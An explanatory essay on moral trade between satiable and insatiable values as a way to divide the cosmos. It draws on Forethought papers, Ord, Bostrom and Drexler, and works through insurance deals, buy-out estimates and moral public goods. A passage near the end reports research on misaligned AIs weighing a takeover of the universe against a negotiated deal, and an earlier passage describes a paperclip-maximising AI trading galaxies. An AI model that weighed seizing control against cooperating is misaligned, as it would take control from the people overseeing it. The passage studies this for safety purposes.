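# Trade between satiable and insatiable values as a route to good futures

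## What the argument claims and the ideas it rests on

Trade between satiable and insatiable values is one proposed way for people with very different moral views to share the long-run future. People with satiable values would be nearly content with a small share of the universe's resources, while people with insatiable values would always prefer more. If the first group lets the second have most of the universe and gets something it likes better in return, both can end up close to their ideal.

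Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give the simplest case in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in the "Better Futures" series from the research organisation Forethought. In their example, most of society holds fairly common-sense moral views, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the sum of wellbeing to be as large as possible. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of what people now want. The utilitarians take every other galaxy humanity can reach and fill it with whatever produces the most wellbeing. There are about 20 billion such galaxies, according to the preceding essay in the series, *No Easy Eutopia*, so the utilitarians give up about one part in 20 billion of what they could have had. The majority gives up almost nothing it cares about.

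Moorhouse and MacAskill think society could arrive at this division even if the utilitarians were a much smaller minority. They mostly imagine the parties trading claims to distant galaxies before anyone has settled them.

### Satiable, diminishing and linear values

A value is satiable if a small share of the available resources satisfies it almost fully. It is diminishing if each further unit is worth less than the last, though it may always be worth something. It is linear, or insatiable, if doubling the resources always doubles their worth. The table uses one formula for each kind, with scores running from 0 (no galaxies) to about 1 (all 20 billion). The satiable score is x/(x + 0.01), the diminishing score is ln(1 + x)/ln(1 + N), and the linear score is x/N, where x is the number of galaxies held and N is 20 billion.

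| Galaxies held | Satiable | Diminishing (logarithmic) | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.00000000005 |
| 200 million (1%) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 10 billion (50%) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 20 billion (all) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Milky Way example pairs the satiable column with the linear one. Someone with the logarithmic value would be much less willing to trade, since one galaxy leaves them at 3% of the value they could have, so diminishing returns alone don't mean a value can be satisfied with few resources. The figure depends on the unit. If we count the roughly 10²² reachable stars instead of galaxies, one galaxy's worth of stars gets them to 53%.

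"Satiable" is also easy to confuse with "bounded". A bounded moral view sets an upper limit on how good a future can be, but that limit may be too far off to matter in practice. If 0.01 in the satiable formula is replaced with 10¹⁵, the score still can't exceed 1, but 10 billion galaxies now give almost exactly half as much as 20 billion, so anyone with that value will bargain as if it were linear.

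Forethought expects any bounded view that assesses the universe as a whole to be nearly linear over the range humanity can affect. The universe is probably so large, and home to so many other civilisations, that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. On this analysis, a bounded view is satiable only if its limit is low and applies to the difference humanity makes. Conversely, the logarithmic value has no upper limit, but its returns still diminish.

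The philosopher Nick Bostrom used similar vocabulary a decade earlier for a different purpose. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), he looked for simple goals that people could give a superintelligent AI if they couldn't work out how to give it human values in full. He described parts of human values as "highly resource-satiable". He counted hedonistic utilitarianism as insatiable because, on that view, one more happy mind adds as much value when ten billion already exist as when ten do.

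In his worked example, an AI that mainly wants paperclips controls 10¹¹ galaxies and is willing to trade 10⁹ of them to AIs elsewhere. Suppose those AIs capture only 1% of the surplus, only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and those values carry only 1% of the weight in their decisions. A thousand galaxies would still be used to benefit humans, which is plenty if human values are satiable.

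Bostrom's two terms match the first and last columns of the table, and he has no separate term for the middle one. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) also lack one in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, where they expect a small fraction of the wealth that follows superintelligence to "nearly max out" many values with diminishing returns. They limit this claim to "reasonable expenditure brackets". The limit is necessary because 1% of all galaxies brings the logarithmic value only to 0.81.

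### Why a good future might depend on a minority

Forethought's interest in trade starts from its "no easy eutopia" claim, which is that without serious, coordinated efforts to bring about the best outcomes, only a narrow range of the futures open to a surviving humanity would be even mostly great. A mostly-great future has at least 50% of the value of the "best feasible" future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90%. Forethought uses gambles to compare these values. A future is worth less than half as much as the best feasible future if a coin-flip between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain.

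Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a common-sense utopia could lose most of its potential value through a mistake that leaves nobody in it discontented. In this utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them happy and free, with no war and very little animal suffering. But it might be far too small, treat digital minds as property, or promote the wrong kind of wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how such flaws can remove most of a future's value with a toy model, in which that value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034.

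They then go through the types of moral view systematically. On a linear view, a mostly-great future has to use most of the reachable resources, and use them in close to the best possible way, because the best uses are probably far better than nearly all the others. The more forgiving views are bounded, with a low limit, and subtract bads from goods before applying that limit. If a bounded view with a low limit instead scores goods and bads separately, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars falls short of mostly-great when as little as one star system's worth of it is bad.

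Forethought finds those views implausible, partly because of what they imply about a future with a million galaxies of bads exactly offset by goods elsewhere. They imply that this future would be no better than extinction, and that adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly-great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the narrow-target claim is not intuitively obvious. Linear views also have odd implications, such as that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system. A reader who finds this harder to accept than the million-galaxy case has a reason to think good futures are easier to reach, and so less reason to think they depend on trade.

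Forethought doubts that nearly everyone will aim at the narrow target, though its narrowness would matter less if they did. People today agree about health, wealth and autonomy largely because these help with almost any goal, and that agreement may end once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. A life optimised for bliss may look nothing like a life optimised for satisfied preferences. If there are objective moral truths, they may well seem alien to most people and fail to motivate them. If there are none, different people have little reason to reach the same views after reflection. Even two committed utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, and because the target is so narrow, each could lose most of the value they hoped for.

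The argument does not depend on moral realism, even though it refers to a "correct" moral view. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that antirealists read the phrase as meaning the preferences one would have after some ideal process of reflection.

The remaining possibility is that only some people come to hold the correct view and want to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill set the lower limit at about one person in a million, weighted by power, which is a rough stipulation. One in a million of today's population is around 8,000 people. A minority with a millionth of the power would start with a claim on about 20,000 of the 20 billion galaxies. If its view is linear, and the other galaxies go to uses it considers nearly worthless, it would have to increase its holdings 500,000-fold through trade to reach the 50% mark.

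### Moral trade and earlier plans to divide the cosmos

Moral trade might do this. It is an exchange in which parties with different moral views each expect to make the world better by their own standards. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the idea in the academic paper *Moral Trade* (2015), ten years before the Forethought series. In the paper's opening example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally, and he eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. Without changing each other's moral views, they agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1% of her income to poverty relief. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Paul gives up a small convenience, and the poor receive several hundred dollars more a year.

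Ord's formal definition is a little wider and covers any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. He calls a trade pure when both sides think the result is morally better, and mixed otherwise, as when Victoria pays a stranger to stop eating meat. The wider definition matters for the cosmic version because the sellers there may have no moral aims at all. In his summary of the argument, Will MacAskill supposes that most people in the future are self-interested or favour some misguided ideology, and that only a fraction have the most enlightened values.

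For most of his paper, Ord also sets aside whether a trade is good according to the correct moral theory and considers only gains by the parties' own standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill can't do that, because they ultimately care about how good the world is, on the correct moral view, after the trading is over. A trade can satisfy every party and still fail to achieve most of the value possible on that view.

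The division in the Milky Way example also has earlier versions. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for humans and other Earth life, and radically optimising the rest of the accessible cosmos for some conception of moral value. They trace the theme to 1990s science fiction, and they credit Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a version very close to Forethought's, which would keep the Milky Way for humans and Earth life and turn nearly everything else into matter arranged for pleasure.

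Baum and Owe's main argument for the split is that neither side gives up much. The Milky Way has 10¹¹ to 10¹² stars and is one of a similar number of galaxies, so preservationists could have the whole galaxy and still leave almost all of the cosmos for the optimisers. But their proposal is about what humanity should do with the cosmos, and it doesn't require anyone to trade. Forethought asks whether people who disagree would reach a similar result by bargaining, which depends on what each side owns at the start and why the satiable side would sell.

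Baum and Owe also discuss, sceptically, the view of some environmental ethicists that natural processes have value throughout the cosmos, even on lifeless worlds, and should all be preserved. People who hold this view would not be content with one galaxy, so the deal would not work with them. An environmentalist is a satiable trading partner only if what they care about is close to Earth.

### How confident Moorhouse and MacAskill are

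Forethought calls partial agreement on the correct view, followed by trade, "the most likely way in which we reach a mostly-great future", though only under the right conditions. This ranks the route above two others that Forethought considers unlikely, in which most people converge on the correct view or society reaches such a future without anyone aiming for it, but does not imply that a mostly-great future is likely.

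Leaving aside threats and outright obstacles such as concentrated power, their biggest reservation about trade concerns linear values. They think gains from trade are especially unlikely if the prevailing views are linear and don't discount future value. If nobody carries out threats to make the world worse, linear views are the only ones on which they expect trade to fall short of a mostly-great future.

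In the Milky Way example, the utilitarians' view is linear, and trade gives them nearly everything because the majority is satiable. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the rest of society will stay that way, since very rich people who have met their satiable wants may turn to linear ones and compete for the same galaxies. They therefore have the least confidence in trade if the correct view is linear, although that is also the case where trade could help most. If the correct view is satiable, its holders need only a small share of resources to begin with, so a huge transfer is unnecessary.

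In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate closer to 10% after hearing some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after analysing them in more depth. These figures are averages over possible futures, so 10% could mean a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future and otherwise a future with no value, or it could mean a certainty of a future a tenth as good as the best.

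These figures affect what MacAskill thinks people should work on. He says his own view is close to an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best. On those numbers, removing every risk to survival would add 2 percentage points of the best feasible value, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72.

In his summary, Will MacAskill calls the 5–10% range his "own best guess", and none of these percentages comes from a model. He thinks the prospect of partial agreement plus trade is enough to put the expected value "comfortably above 1%", at least leaving aside the risk of astronomical amounts of suffering, an exclusion he calls a big caveat.

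## Working out what each side would sell, and at what price

A group that already has everything it wants has no reason to sell. In the Milky Way example, the common-sense majority is nearly content with one galaxy. Suppose it starts out owning all 20 billion. To buy most of them, the utilitarians have to offer something that would make the majority better off. More galaxies wouldn't do that, and neither would money if the majority can already afford everything it wants.

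The offer could be tiny. Under the satiable formula in the earlier table, the majority would lose about 0.00000000005 of its score by dropping from 20 billion galaxies to 200 million, so any noticeable benefit would be enough for it to give up 99% of the reachable universe. But there has to be some benefit, because an indifferent owner may keep the galaxies and leave them empty.

Forethought introduces trade with an analogy that doesn't have this problem. A multi-millionaire wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Museums keep some, and a few owners refuse to sell for sentimental reasons. He still ends up with most of the coins, despite having a small fraction of the world's wealth, because the other collectors would rather have his money than their coins. They want the money to buy other things they lack, and would have no use for it if they lacked nothing.

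### What a contented owner might still want

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect some of today's reasons for trade to weaken. Investors often trade because they disagree about the future, and superintelligent advice might remove much of that disagreement. They think other differences would persist even in a technologically mature society. Groups could want different natural resources, such as rocky planets in habitable zones or especially beautiful regions of space. They could also differ in which locations they prefer, how soon they want things, and how much risk they will accept.

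Location helps trade only if the linear side owns something close to home. If the majority already has the whole Milky Way, the linear side has nothing nearer to sell it. If everyone instead starts with an equal share of every galaxy, a utilitarian group with 0.1% of the total owns at least 100 million stars in the Milky Way, which it could swap for distant galaxies. But the majority would already have the other 99.9% of the Milky Way, so it might hardly care about the remaining 0.1%.

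Differences in patience could support much larger trades. Someone who discounts the future at 1% a year values a galaxy received in 1,000 years at about 1/21,000 of the same galaxy today. A linear group that doesn't discount would give up one galaxy's worth of resources now for any larger amount later. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that trade could therefore give people with patient values control of the future much faster than saving would. These trades work only while the linear group has early resources that the other side still lacks, and a very rich society may have few such resources.

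The satiable side can also sell things other than galaxies. If most people care little about the welfare of digital minds and could improve it with little sacrifice, a minority that does care could offer them something in return for doing so. But this has the same difficulty, since the minority still needs something to offer.

Certainty is probably the best candidate. An owner can expect to get far more than it needs on average and still face a real chance of getting nothing. For example, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that even a very advanced society might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. People alive now don't even know whether they will own anything in space.

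### Selling certainty

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a satiable group needs 10 galaxies and has no use for more. It has an even chance of receiving 1,980 galaxies or none. A linear group holds 20 for certain. The linear group agrees to give the satiable group 10 galaxies now in exchange for all 1,980 if the satiable group receives them.

| | Good case | Bad case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
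| Satiable group without the deal | 1,980 | 0 | 990 |
| Satiable group with the deal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Linear group without the deal | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Linear group with the deal | 1,990 | 10 | 1,000 |

The satiable group gives up 99% of its expected galaxies but is better off, because it now has enough in both cases. The linear group's expected number of galaxies rises 50-fold, although in the bad case it loses half of what it had.

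A seller who values each extra galaxy less than the last wants more in return than a satiable seller does. Suppose the seller's value is the logarithm of the number of galaxies they hold, and they have an even chance of 1,600 galaxies or 1. They value this gamble the same as 40 galaxies for certain, because going from 1 to 40 and from 40 to 1,600 both multiply their holdings by 40, which adds the same value each time. A linear buyer values the gamble at 800.5 galaxies, so both sides can still gain. But if the buyer gives 40 galaxies for it, they get about 20 expected galaxies for each certain one, compared with 99 from the satiable group.

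The gap widens as the good case grows. If the good case were 100 times larger, the satiable group would still settle for 10 galaxies, while the logarithmic seller would want 400. The logarithmic seller also needs much less insurance if the bad case is tolerable. It would value an even chance of 1,600 or 400 galaxies the same as a guaranteed 800, which is not far below the average of 1,000.

Fin Moorhouse gives a more modest example in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper about deals people might make before an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid AI-driven progress. Annie values resources linearly and Bob values them logarithmically. Each will get 100 units if total resources turn out to be large and 10 if they turn out to be small, with equal probability. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units in the large case, and she agrees to give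 him 8 in the small one. The deal raises Annie's expected holding from 55 units to 66. It also raises the guaranteed amount that Bob would value as much as his uncertain holding, from 31.6 units to 35.5.

Even if Annie took all the gains from trade, she couldn't get above 75, because she has only 10 units to offer in the small case. This model is probably more realistic than the 50-fold deal, because the insurer faces the same risk as the customer and so is short of resources when the customer needs them.

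### What sets the price

In the galaxy illustration, the linear group would give up its 10 galaxies for anything above 20 in the good case, since it values an even chance of 20 at 10. The satiable group would give up to 1,980. If only one linear group offers this insurance, it might get close to 1,980. If several offer it, they can undercut one another until they get only about 20, which leaves them almost no gain. The satiable group would then have about 1,960 galaxies left in the good case that it doesn't need and has no particular reason to sell.

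A fully satiable seller might not bargain that hard, because each of these offers would satisfy it. It might instead choose, for example, the buyer who can deliver soonest or whose plans it finds least objectionable. Neither criterion reliably favours buyers with the correct moral view, and someone who values owning galaxies for its own sake can make the same offer as a utilitarian.

Buyers who share a moral view have less reason to outbid each other. Moorhouse points out that when one of them gains influence over the future, the others benefit as if they had made the deal themselves. They could therefore buy as a group, although any member might hold out for better terms.

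Satiable groups can also insure one another if their risks are independent. Suppose ten groups each have a 50% chance of getting 1,980 galaxies and otherwise get none. The chance that all ten get none is 1 in 1,024, and a single winner could give every group the 10 galaxies it needs. Linear groups can therefore charge high prices only for insurance against risks that would hit most satiable groups together, such as a decision that nobody may own anything in space. To pay out, the linear groups would need wealth that survives the same decision.

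Moorhouse also calculates a limit on what a small buyer can gain in a large market where prices match the odds. His buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular moral theory is correct, in which case resources would do 100 times as much good. If the buyer sells everything they would own in the other 90% of cases, their holdings in the important case grow at most tenfold, and their expected impact rises about ninefold. The limit is one divided by the probability of the important case, however much the buyer cares about that case. If the probability is 50%, the limit is twofold, so the 50-fold gain in the illustration depends on a price far from the odds.

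### Why the deal has to come early

Insurance works only while both outcomes are possible. Once the satiable group knows it will get 1,980 galaxies, it doesn't need the linear group's 10, and once it knows it will get none, it has nothing to offer in return. Partial news can also end the deal. If both sides come to think the good case has less than a 1 in 198 chance, the linear group won't promise its 10 galaxies even in exchange for all 1,980.

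In Moorhouse's example of such a deal, Beth will pay Bill if private owners have received space resources by 2060, and Bill will pay Beth if they haven't. Bill's value is closer to linear, so he accepts more risk in return for a larger expected holding, while Beth's future wealth becomes more predictable. They can both gain even if they agree on the odds.

A lot depends on the agreement's wording. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggested a ban on settling other star systems before 2100, which would postpone decisions about how to divide up space. If the ban also delayed private ownership, Bill would owe Beth in 2060, even if private owners received everything in 2101.

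People may turn to linear wants once they are very rich, which may be another reason to bargain early. Moorhouse and MacAskill think many people might get most of what they want from a bargain made today, because they still lack goods with steeply diminishing returns.

### Which promises courts would enforce

Whether Beth and Bill could rely on their contract depends on how people come to own space resources. The table gives Moorhouse's view of three possibilities.

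| How society allocates space resources | What people could stake beforehand | Legal position now |
|---|---|---|
| By auction | Wealth they already have | Mostly like ordinary contracts |
| As a free distribution | Part of a windfall they may never get | Common-law courts probably wouldn't enforce it |
| With no trading allowed | Votes or political influence | Selling votes is illegal in most democracies; swapping them is effectively legal in the US |

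Auctions are the easiest case. Beth and Bill could each put the same sum in escrow, where a third party holds it until the outcome is known. The winner could then buy twice as many stars as their own stake would buy. Radio spectrum auctions are a partial precedent. People treated the first serious proposal for them as a joke, but the first US auction raised more than $600 million, and companies now routinely trade spectrum licences.

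For the free distribution, Moorhouse imagines that the US government gives every citizen an equal, tradeable "star credit". If these credits became most of the country's wealth, bets staked in today's money would be too small to matter much. People would have to pledge some of their future credits instead, which escrow can't hold because nobody owns them yet. According to Moorhouse, most common-law jurisdictions generally don't let people sign away income they expect from a contract that doesn't yet exist, and they restrict signing away future income that an existing contract guarantees.

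The satiable group's promise of 1,980 galaxies is a pledge of this kind. Courts would most clearly support deals that roughly double a winner's stake, but a 50-fold gain requires a promise that they probably wouldn't enforce.

Private enforcement might fill the gap. Moorhouse suggests that both sides could agree on an AI arbitrator, and he and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible. A commenter on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often broken deals. In the illustration, the satiable group would have to pay when it held 1,990 galaxies and its insurer held 10. But if it were still satiable, it would gain almost nothing by refusing, so default is mainly a danger if its wants have grown in the meantime.

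### Selling before people understand what they own

Even a reliable contract could be a bad one if people sign it before they are wise enough to make such an enormous decision, which is Moorhouse's main worry about early deals. Someone might sell their claim to future resources because they can't imagine wanting much more than they have, then find many uses for those resources. If AI had taken over most work by then, they couldn't earn the wealth back.

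He compares this with Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen an equal number of vouchers representing shares of national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and knowing little about stock markets, sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A few insiders became extremely rich.

This is a serious problem for the trade argument, because the Russian sales looked much like the sales it relies on. People with satiable values would also sell nearly everything for a trivial sum. One can't tell from the price alone whether a seller is content with little or doesn't know what the claim is worth. The insiders who bought the vouchers did well because they had money and information early, not because they had good values.

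Moorhouse considers several safeguards. People might have to pass a test of whether they understand a deal before entering it, though it would be hard to agree on a standard. Courts can already cancel contracts on grounds such as duress or mistake, and that power could extend to deals that were clearly unwise given what people knew at the time. The parties could also agree in advance that a future AI model may void their contract. The model would have to distinguish bad reasoning from bad luck, since the loser of a bet always regrets the outcome.

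He thinks a cap may be more robust. If nobody can stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, nobody can lose more than that through an early mistake. But the cap would also shrink the gains. In the illustration, the satiable group could promise only 198 galaxies, and the linear group's expected holding would rise to 109 instead of 1,000. If the cap also applied to the linear group, it could hand over only 2 of its 20 galaxies, and the satiable group would need five such insurers.

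Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested an alternative in a comment on Moorhouse's 2026 forum post about the paper. If a future actor can be trusted to cancel a bad deal, the two sides could agree now only on general principles of exchange and let wiser people fill in the terms later. This would reduce the risk of locking in a foolish price. But whoever wins will have a strong interest in how people interpret the principles, so the agreement still has to bind each side before it knows whether it has won.

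Moorhouse thinks none of the safeguards is foolproof, but he is confident that enabling some deals, with the right protections, is better than enabling none. He favours allowing the most promising deals gradually.

### Abundance and the motive to grab

All these trades assume that people will bargain rather than take what they want. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that the prospect of great abundance makes taking less attractive. He considers two actors dividing a fixed stock of resources, where one gains only if the other loses. If the total is about to grow by half, each still has a strong incentive to try for 90% of it. If it is about to grow 1,000-fold, an equal share will make each of them hugely better off, and getting 90% instead would add relatively little.

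A calculation based on his set-up suggests how large the effect is. Suppose each actor starts with half the resources, values resources logarithmically, and keeps only its original holding if a grab fails. If the total grows by 50%, trying to grab 90% of it is better than accepting an equal share when the chance of success is above 41%. If the total grows 1,000-fold, the chance has to be above 92%. For an actor that values resources linearly, the threshold rises only from 29% to 56%. Abundance therefore does much less to restrain the parties who most want more galaxies.

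Drexler recognises other limits. People may want higher status than others, which growth can't give to everyone, and he calls the desire for power over others "problematic". He also thinks actors with unequal resources could still be secure against each other, but leaves the details for further work. His argument doesn't solve the seller's problem either, because an owner who cares little about getting a larger share may also care little about what others would pay for it.

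MacAskill applies similar reasoning to AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says that a risk-averse AI, which prefers a guarantee of some of what it wants to a small chance of much more, would be more likely to make a deal and less likely to attempt a takeover. He and the philosopher Elliott Thornley develop the idea in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). If an AI values resources linearly and has an even chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would accept a modest offer, but only if it thought people were more likely to honor the offer than a takeover was to succeed.

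## Estimating how much of the future the right buyers would hold

The people who buy galaxies from satiable owners have linear values, and many of them may have aims that are worthless on the correct moral view. If all linear buyers buy in proportion to what they already own, those who hold the correct view end up with the same share of the galaxies sold as they had of linear buyers' wealth, however many satiable sellers there were.

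Suppose the people who hold the correct view own 1% of everything. If they are the only linear buyers, like the utilitarians in the Milky Way example, they end up with nearly all of the future. If they are among linear buyers who together own 10%, they end up with a tenth of it. If everyone is linear, nobody sells and they keep their 1%.

### Why very rich people may want more galaxies

Few people today want anything on a cosmic scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this to change as people become millions or even billions of times richer, because people first buy the things whose extra units fall steeply in value. They represent such a person with a quasilinear utility function, U = f(x) + y, with diminishing returns to x and constant returns to y. For example, let f(x) be 1,000 × ln(x). The thousandth unit of x then adds about as much as a unit of y, so the person spends 1,000 units on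 x and everything after that on y. Someone with 2,000 units spends half of them on y, and someone with a million spends 99.9%.

If y stands for doing good, this is a reason for optimism, because even a weak wish to do good would eventually take up almost all of a person's spending. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that if people decide deliberately how to use resources, most would go to whichever wants diminish most slowly. But those wants could be selfish. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. They might collect galaxies, or fill them with shrines to their own image. They might also want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has, so no fixed number would be enough while the rival kept building.

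Longer life is probably the easiest of these wants to sympathise with. Extra years may keep mattering long after extra rooms in a mansion stop, and resources could limit how many years a person gets. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so they could keep a mind running for roughly a thousand times as long. On this argument, someone who sells 999 of their 1,000 galaxies gives up 99.9% of their possible lifespan. How much that matters depends on how heavily they discount future years. Someone who discounts them at 1% a year gets over 99.99% of the value of an endless life from the first thousand years, so they would still be satiable.

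Billionaires' giving today provides weak evidence. Forethought puts total billionaire wealth at around $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. The $50 billion is an estimate based on two figures: people with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires own around a quarter of that group's wealth.

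MacAskill and Moorhouse add that giving may make up 20–50% of what billionaires spend, because they probably reinvest most of their income. So the 6% figure partly reflects saving, and the savings could later go to charity or heirs, or be spent on galaxies. The figure is also poor evidence about people a million times richer, who could buy things that no billionaire can now, such as copies of themselves.

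The opposing view is that selfish wants will be satisfied fairly easily once everyone is much richer, and that moral values, which can absorb any amount of resources, will then determine how people use most of the universe. Economic competition favours people who are good at accumulating resources, but it may leave them free to decide how to use them. On the other hand, people today are far richer than their ancestors and don't obviously give away a larger share of their income. They spend most of it on themselves, their families and their friends. It's hard to settle this from history, because nobody has been rich enough to run out of selfish things to buy. And even if moral values do determine how most resources are used, they could be the wrong values, since someone who wants to build endless temples to their god may also value each additional temple as much as the last.

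### The "10 in N" estimate

Weighing these considerations, Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if 1 in N people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists make up something like 10 in N of the people with approximately linear preferences of any kind. If all the altruists have approximately linear preferences, this amounts to assuming that one person in ten does.

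Cosmic-scale values are rare today and unusually common among altruists, which suggests that altruists will have few competitors. But great wealth or reflection with the help of superintelligent AI could make linear wants much more common.

The table applies their guess to a complete buy-out, in which linear holders acquire practically everything.

| Altruists in the population | Share of resources before trade | Share after the buy-out |
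|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

If the correct view is linear and everyone else's projects are nearly worthless by its standards, a mostly-great future requires N to be 20 or less. The buy-out multiplies the altruists' holdings by ten in every row. The one-in-a-million minority ends up with about 200,000 galaxies, far short of the 10 billion it needs.

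These figures assume that everyone starts with equal wealth, that linear holders buy in proportion to their wealth, and that all the altruists hold the correct view. Altruists might do better if they are richer than average. If each altruist in the 1-in-100 row owned three times as much as each other linear buyer, their share after the buy-out would be 25% instead of 10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest this could happen because people with impartial values may save more and have more children. But selfish people can be patient too, and the most important decisions may come too early for differences in saving to matter.

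Disagreement among the altruists would reduce the share. If the altruists in the 1-in-20 row were evenly divided between five incompatible moral views, the correct one would get 10%.

The factor of ten is also very uncertain. If one person in 100 had linear values, only one in 200 would need to hold the correct view, but if everyone had linear values, half the population would need to hold it.

### Hybrid goods

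Altruists who end up with 1% of the galaxies might still gain by trading with the other linear holders. Neither side wants to part with galaxies, but they could agree to use them for a hybrid good, something that scores highly on both views. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

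Suppose two groups each own half the galaxies and see no value in what the other would do alone. Without a deal, each gets 50% of the value it would get from controlling everything. If they instead fill all the galaxies with a hybrid that each considers 80% as good as its ideal, each gets 80%. Even a perfect hybrid would only double the value each gets without a deal.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill guesses that a hybrid above the 50% mark generally won't exist, because he expects the best things on a utilitarian view to be far better than the next best. A hundred equal groups could in principle gain a hundredfold, but only from a hybrid that was nearly ideal on all hundred views.

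A small group could more than double the value it gets by trading with a single partner. Altruists with 1% of the galaxies could offer their whole share to the owner of the other 99%, in return for changes to everything the owner builds. The owner would accept any changes that reduced the enlarged project's value to them by less than 1%. If those changes made every galaxy 20% as good as the altruists' ideal, the altruists would gain twentyfold. But a mostly-great future would require changes that make every galaxy at least half as good as the best possible one, while still reducing the project's value to the owner by less than 1%.

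MacAskill accepts that changes that take few resources can sometimes do a lot of good. For example, if one group's project causes suffering only as a side effect, another group could pay for a redesign that avoids it. He thinks people who care about animals could end factory farming this way if such agreements were easier to make. He doubts that these cases will be common on a cosmic scale, because he expects most groups there to see each other's projects as nearly worthless rather than harmful. Removing the suffering from a worthless project also wouldn't make the project good.

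Views that look similar may gain least from trading with each other. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which deity, and they agree that no activity counts as worshipping both. Either could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

Two groups of utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best could be in Annie and Bob's position. If each thinks the other's favourite experience is a tenth as good as its own, dividing the galaxies equally gives each group 55% of its ideal, so both would prefer a hybrid only if it gave each of them more than 55%.

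### Paying together for something everyone values a little

In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Tom Davidson, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill propose a trade that could bring linear holders much larger gains. A moral public good, such as poverty relief, is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Someone may not care enough about poverty to give up $1,000 alone, but may gladly vote for a tax that takes $1,000 from everyone, including them.

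They imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", an invented name for something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Everyone values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium, and cares almost nothing for anyone else's simulations. Left alone, each person fills their galaxy with their own simulations, which they value at 1. If they all switch to consensium, each person values all million galaxies at a thousandth each, for a total of 1,000.

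Nobody in this example is very altruistic, since each person would spend their whole galaxy on themselves if they decided alone. Yet the shared good gets all million galaxies. If consensium is close to what the correct view recommends, a good future requires many people to care about that view a little and act together, and no longer requires one person in 20 to put it first.

A second example adds ordinary wants. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them, and each person's utility is √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g. Here x is that person's spending on basics such as food and shelter, y is their spending on self-simulations, and g is everyone's combined spending on consensium.

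| Who decides | Basics | Self-simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | $100 trillion minus $400 | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal shares, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal shares, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A person acting alone buys $400 of basics, beyond which another dollar of basics would add less utility than the 0.025 they would get from a dollar of self-simulations. They buy no consensium, because a dollar of it adds only 5 × 10⁻¹². When everyone acts together, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into consensium, which adds 0.05 to that person's utility. That is twice the return on self-simulations, so they stop buying simulations and cut basics to $100. Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505.

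The result depends on the number of people. Everyone in this example values self-simulations five billion times as much as consensium, so four billion people would buy no consensium even if they acted together. Davidson, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively think that ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible and that a few billion is somewhat plausible. If they are right, there is a case for spreading power among a very large number of people.

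### Why they favour taxation

The difficulty is that everyone would rather let the others contribute. In the million-person example, someone who breaks the agreement still gets almost 1,000 from everyone else's consensium, plus 1 from their own simulations. If everyone breaks it for this reason, each person gets only the 1 from their own simulations.

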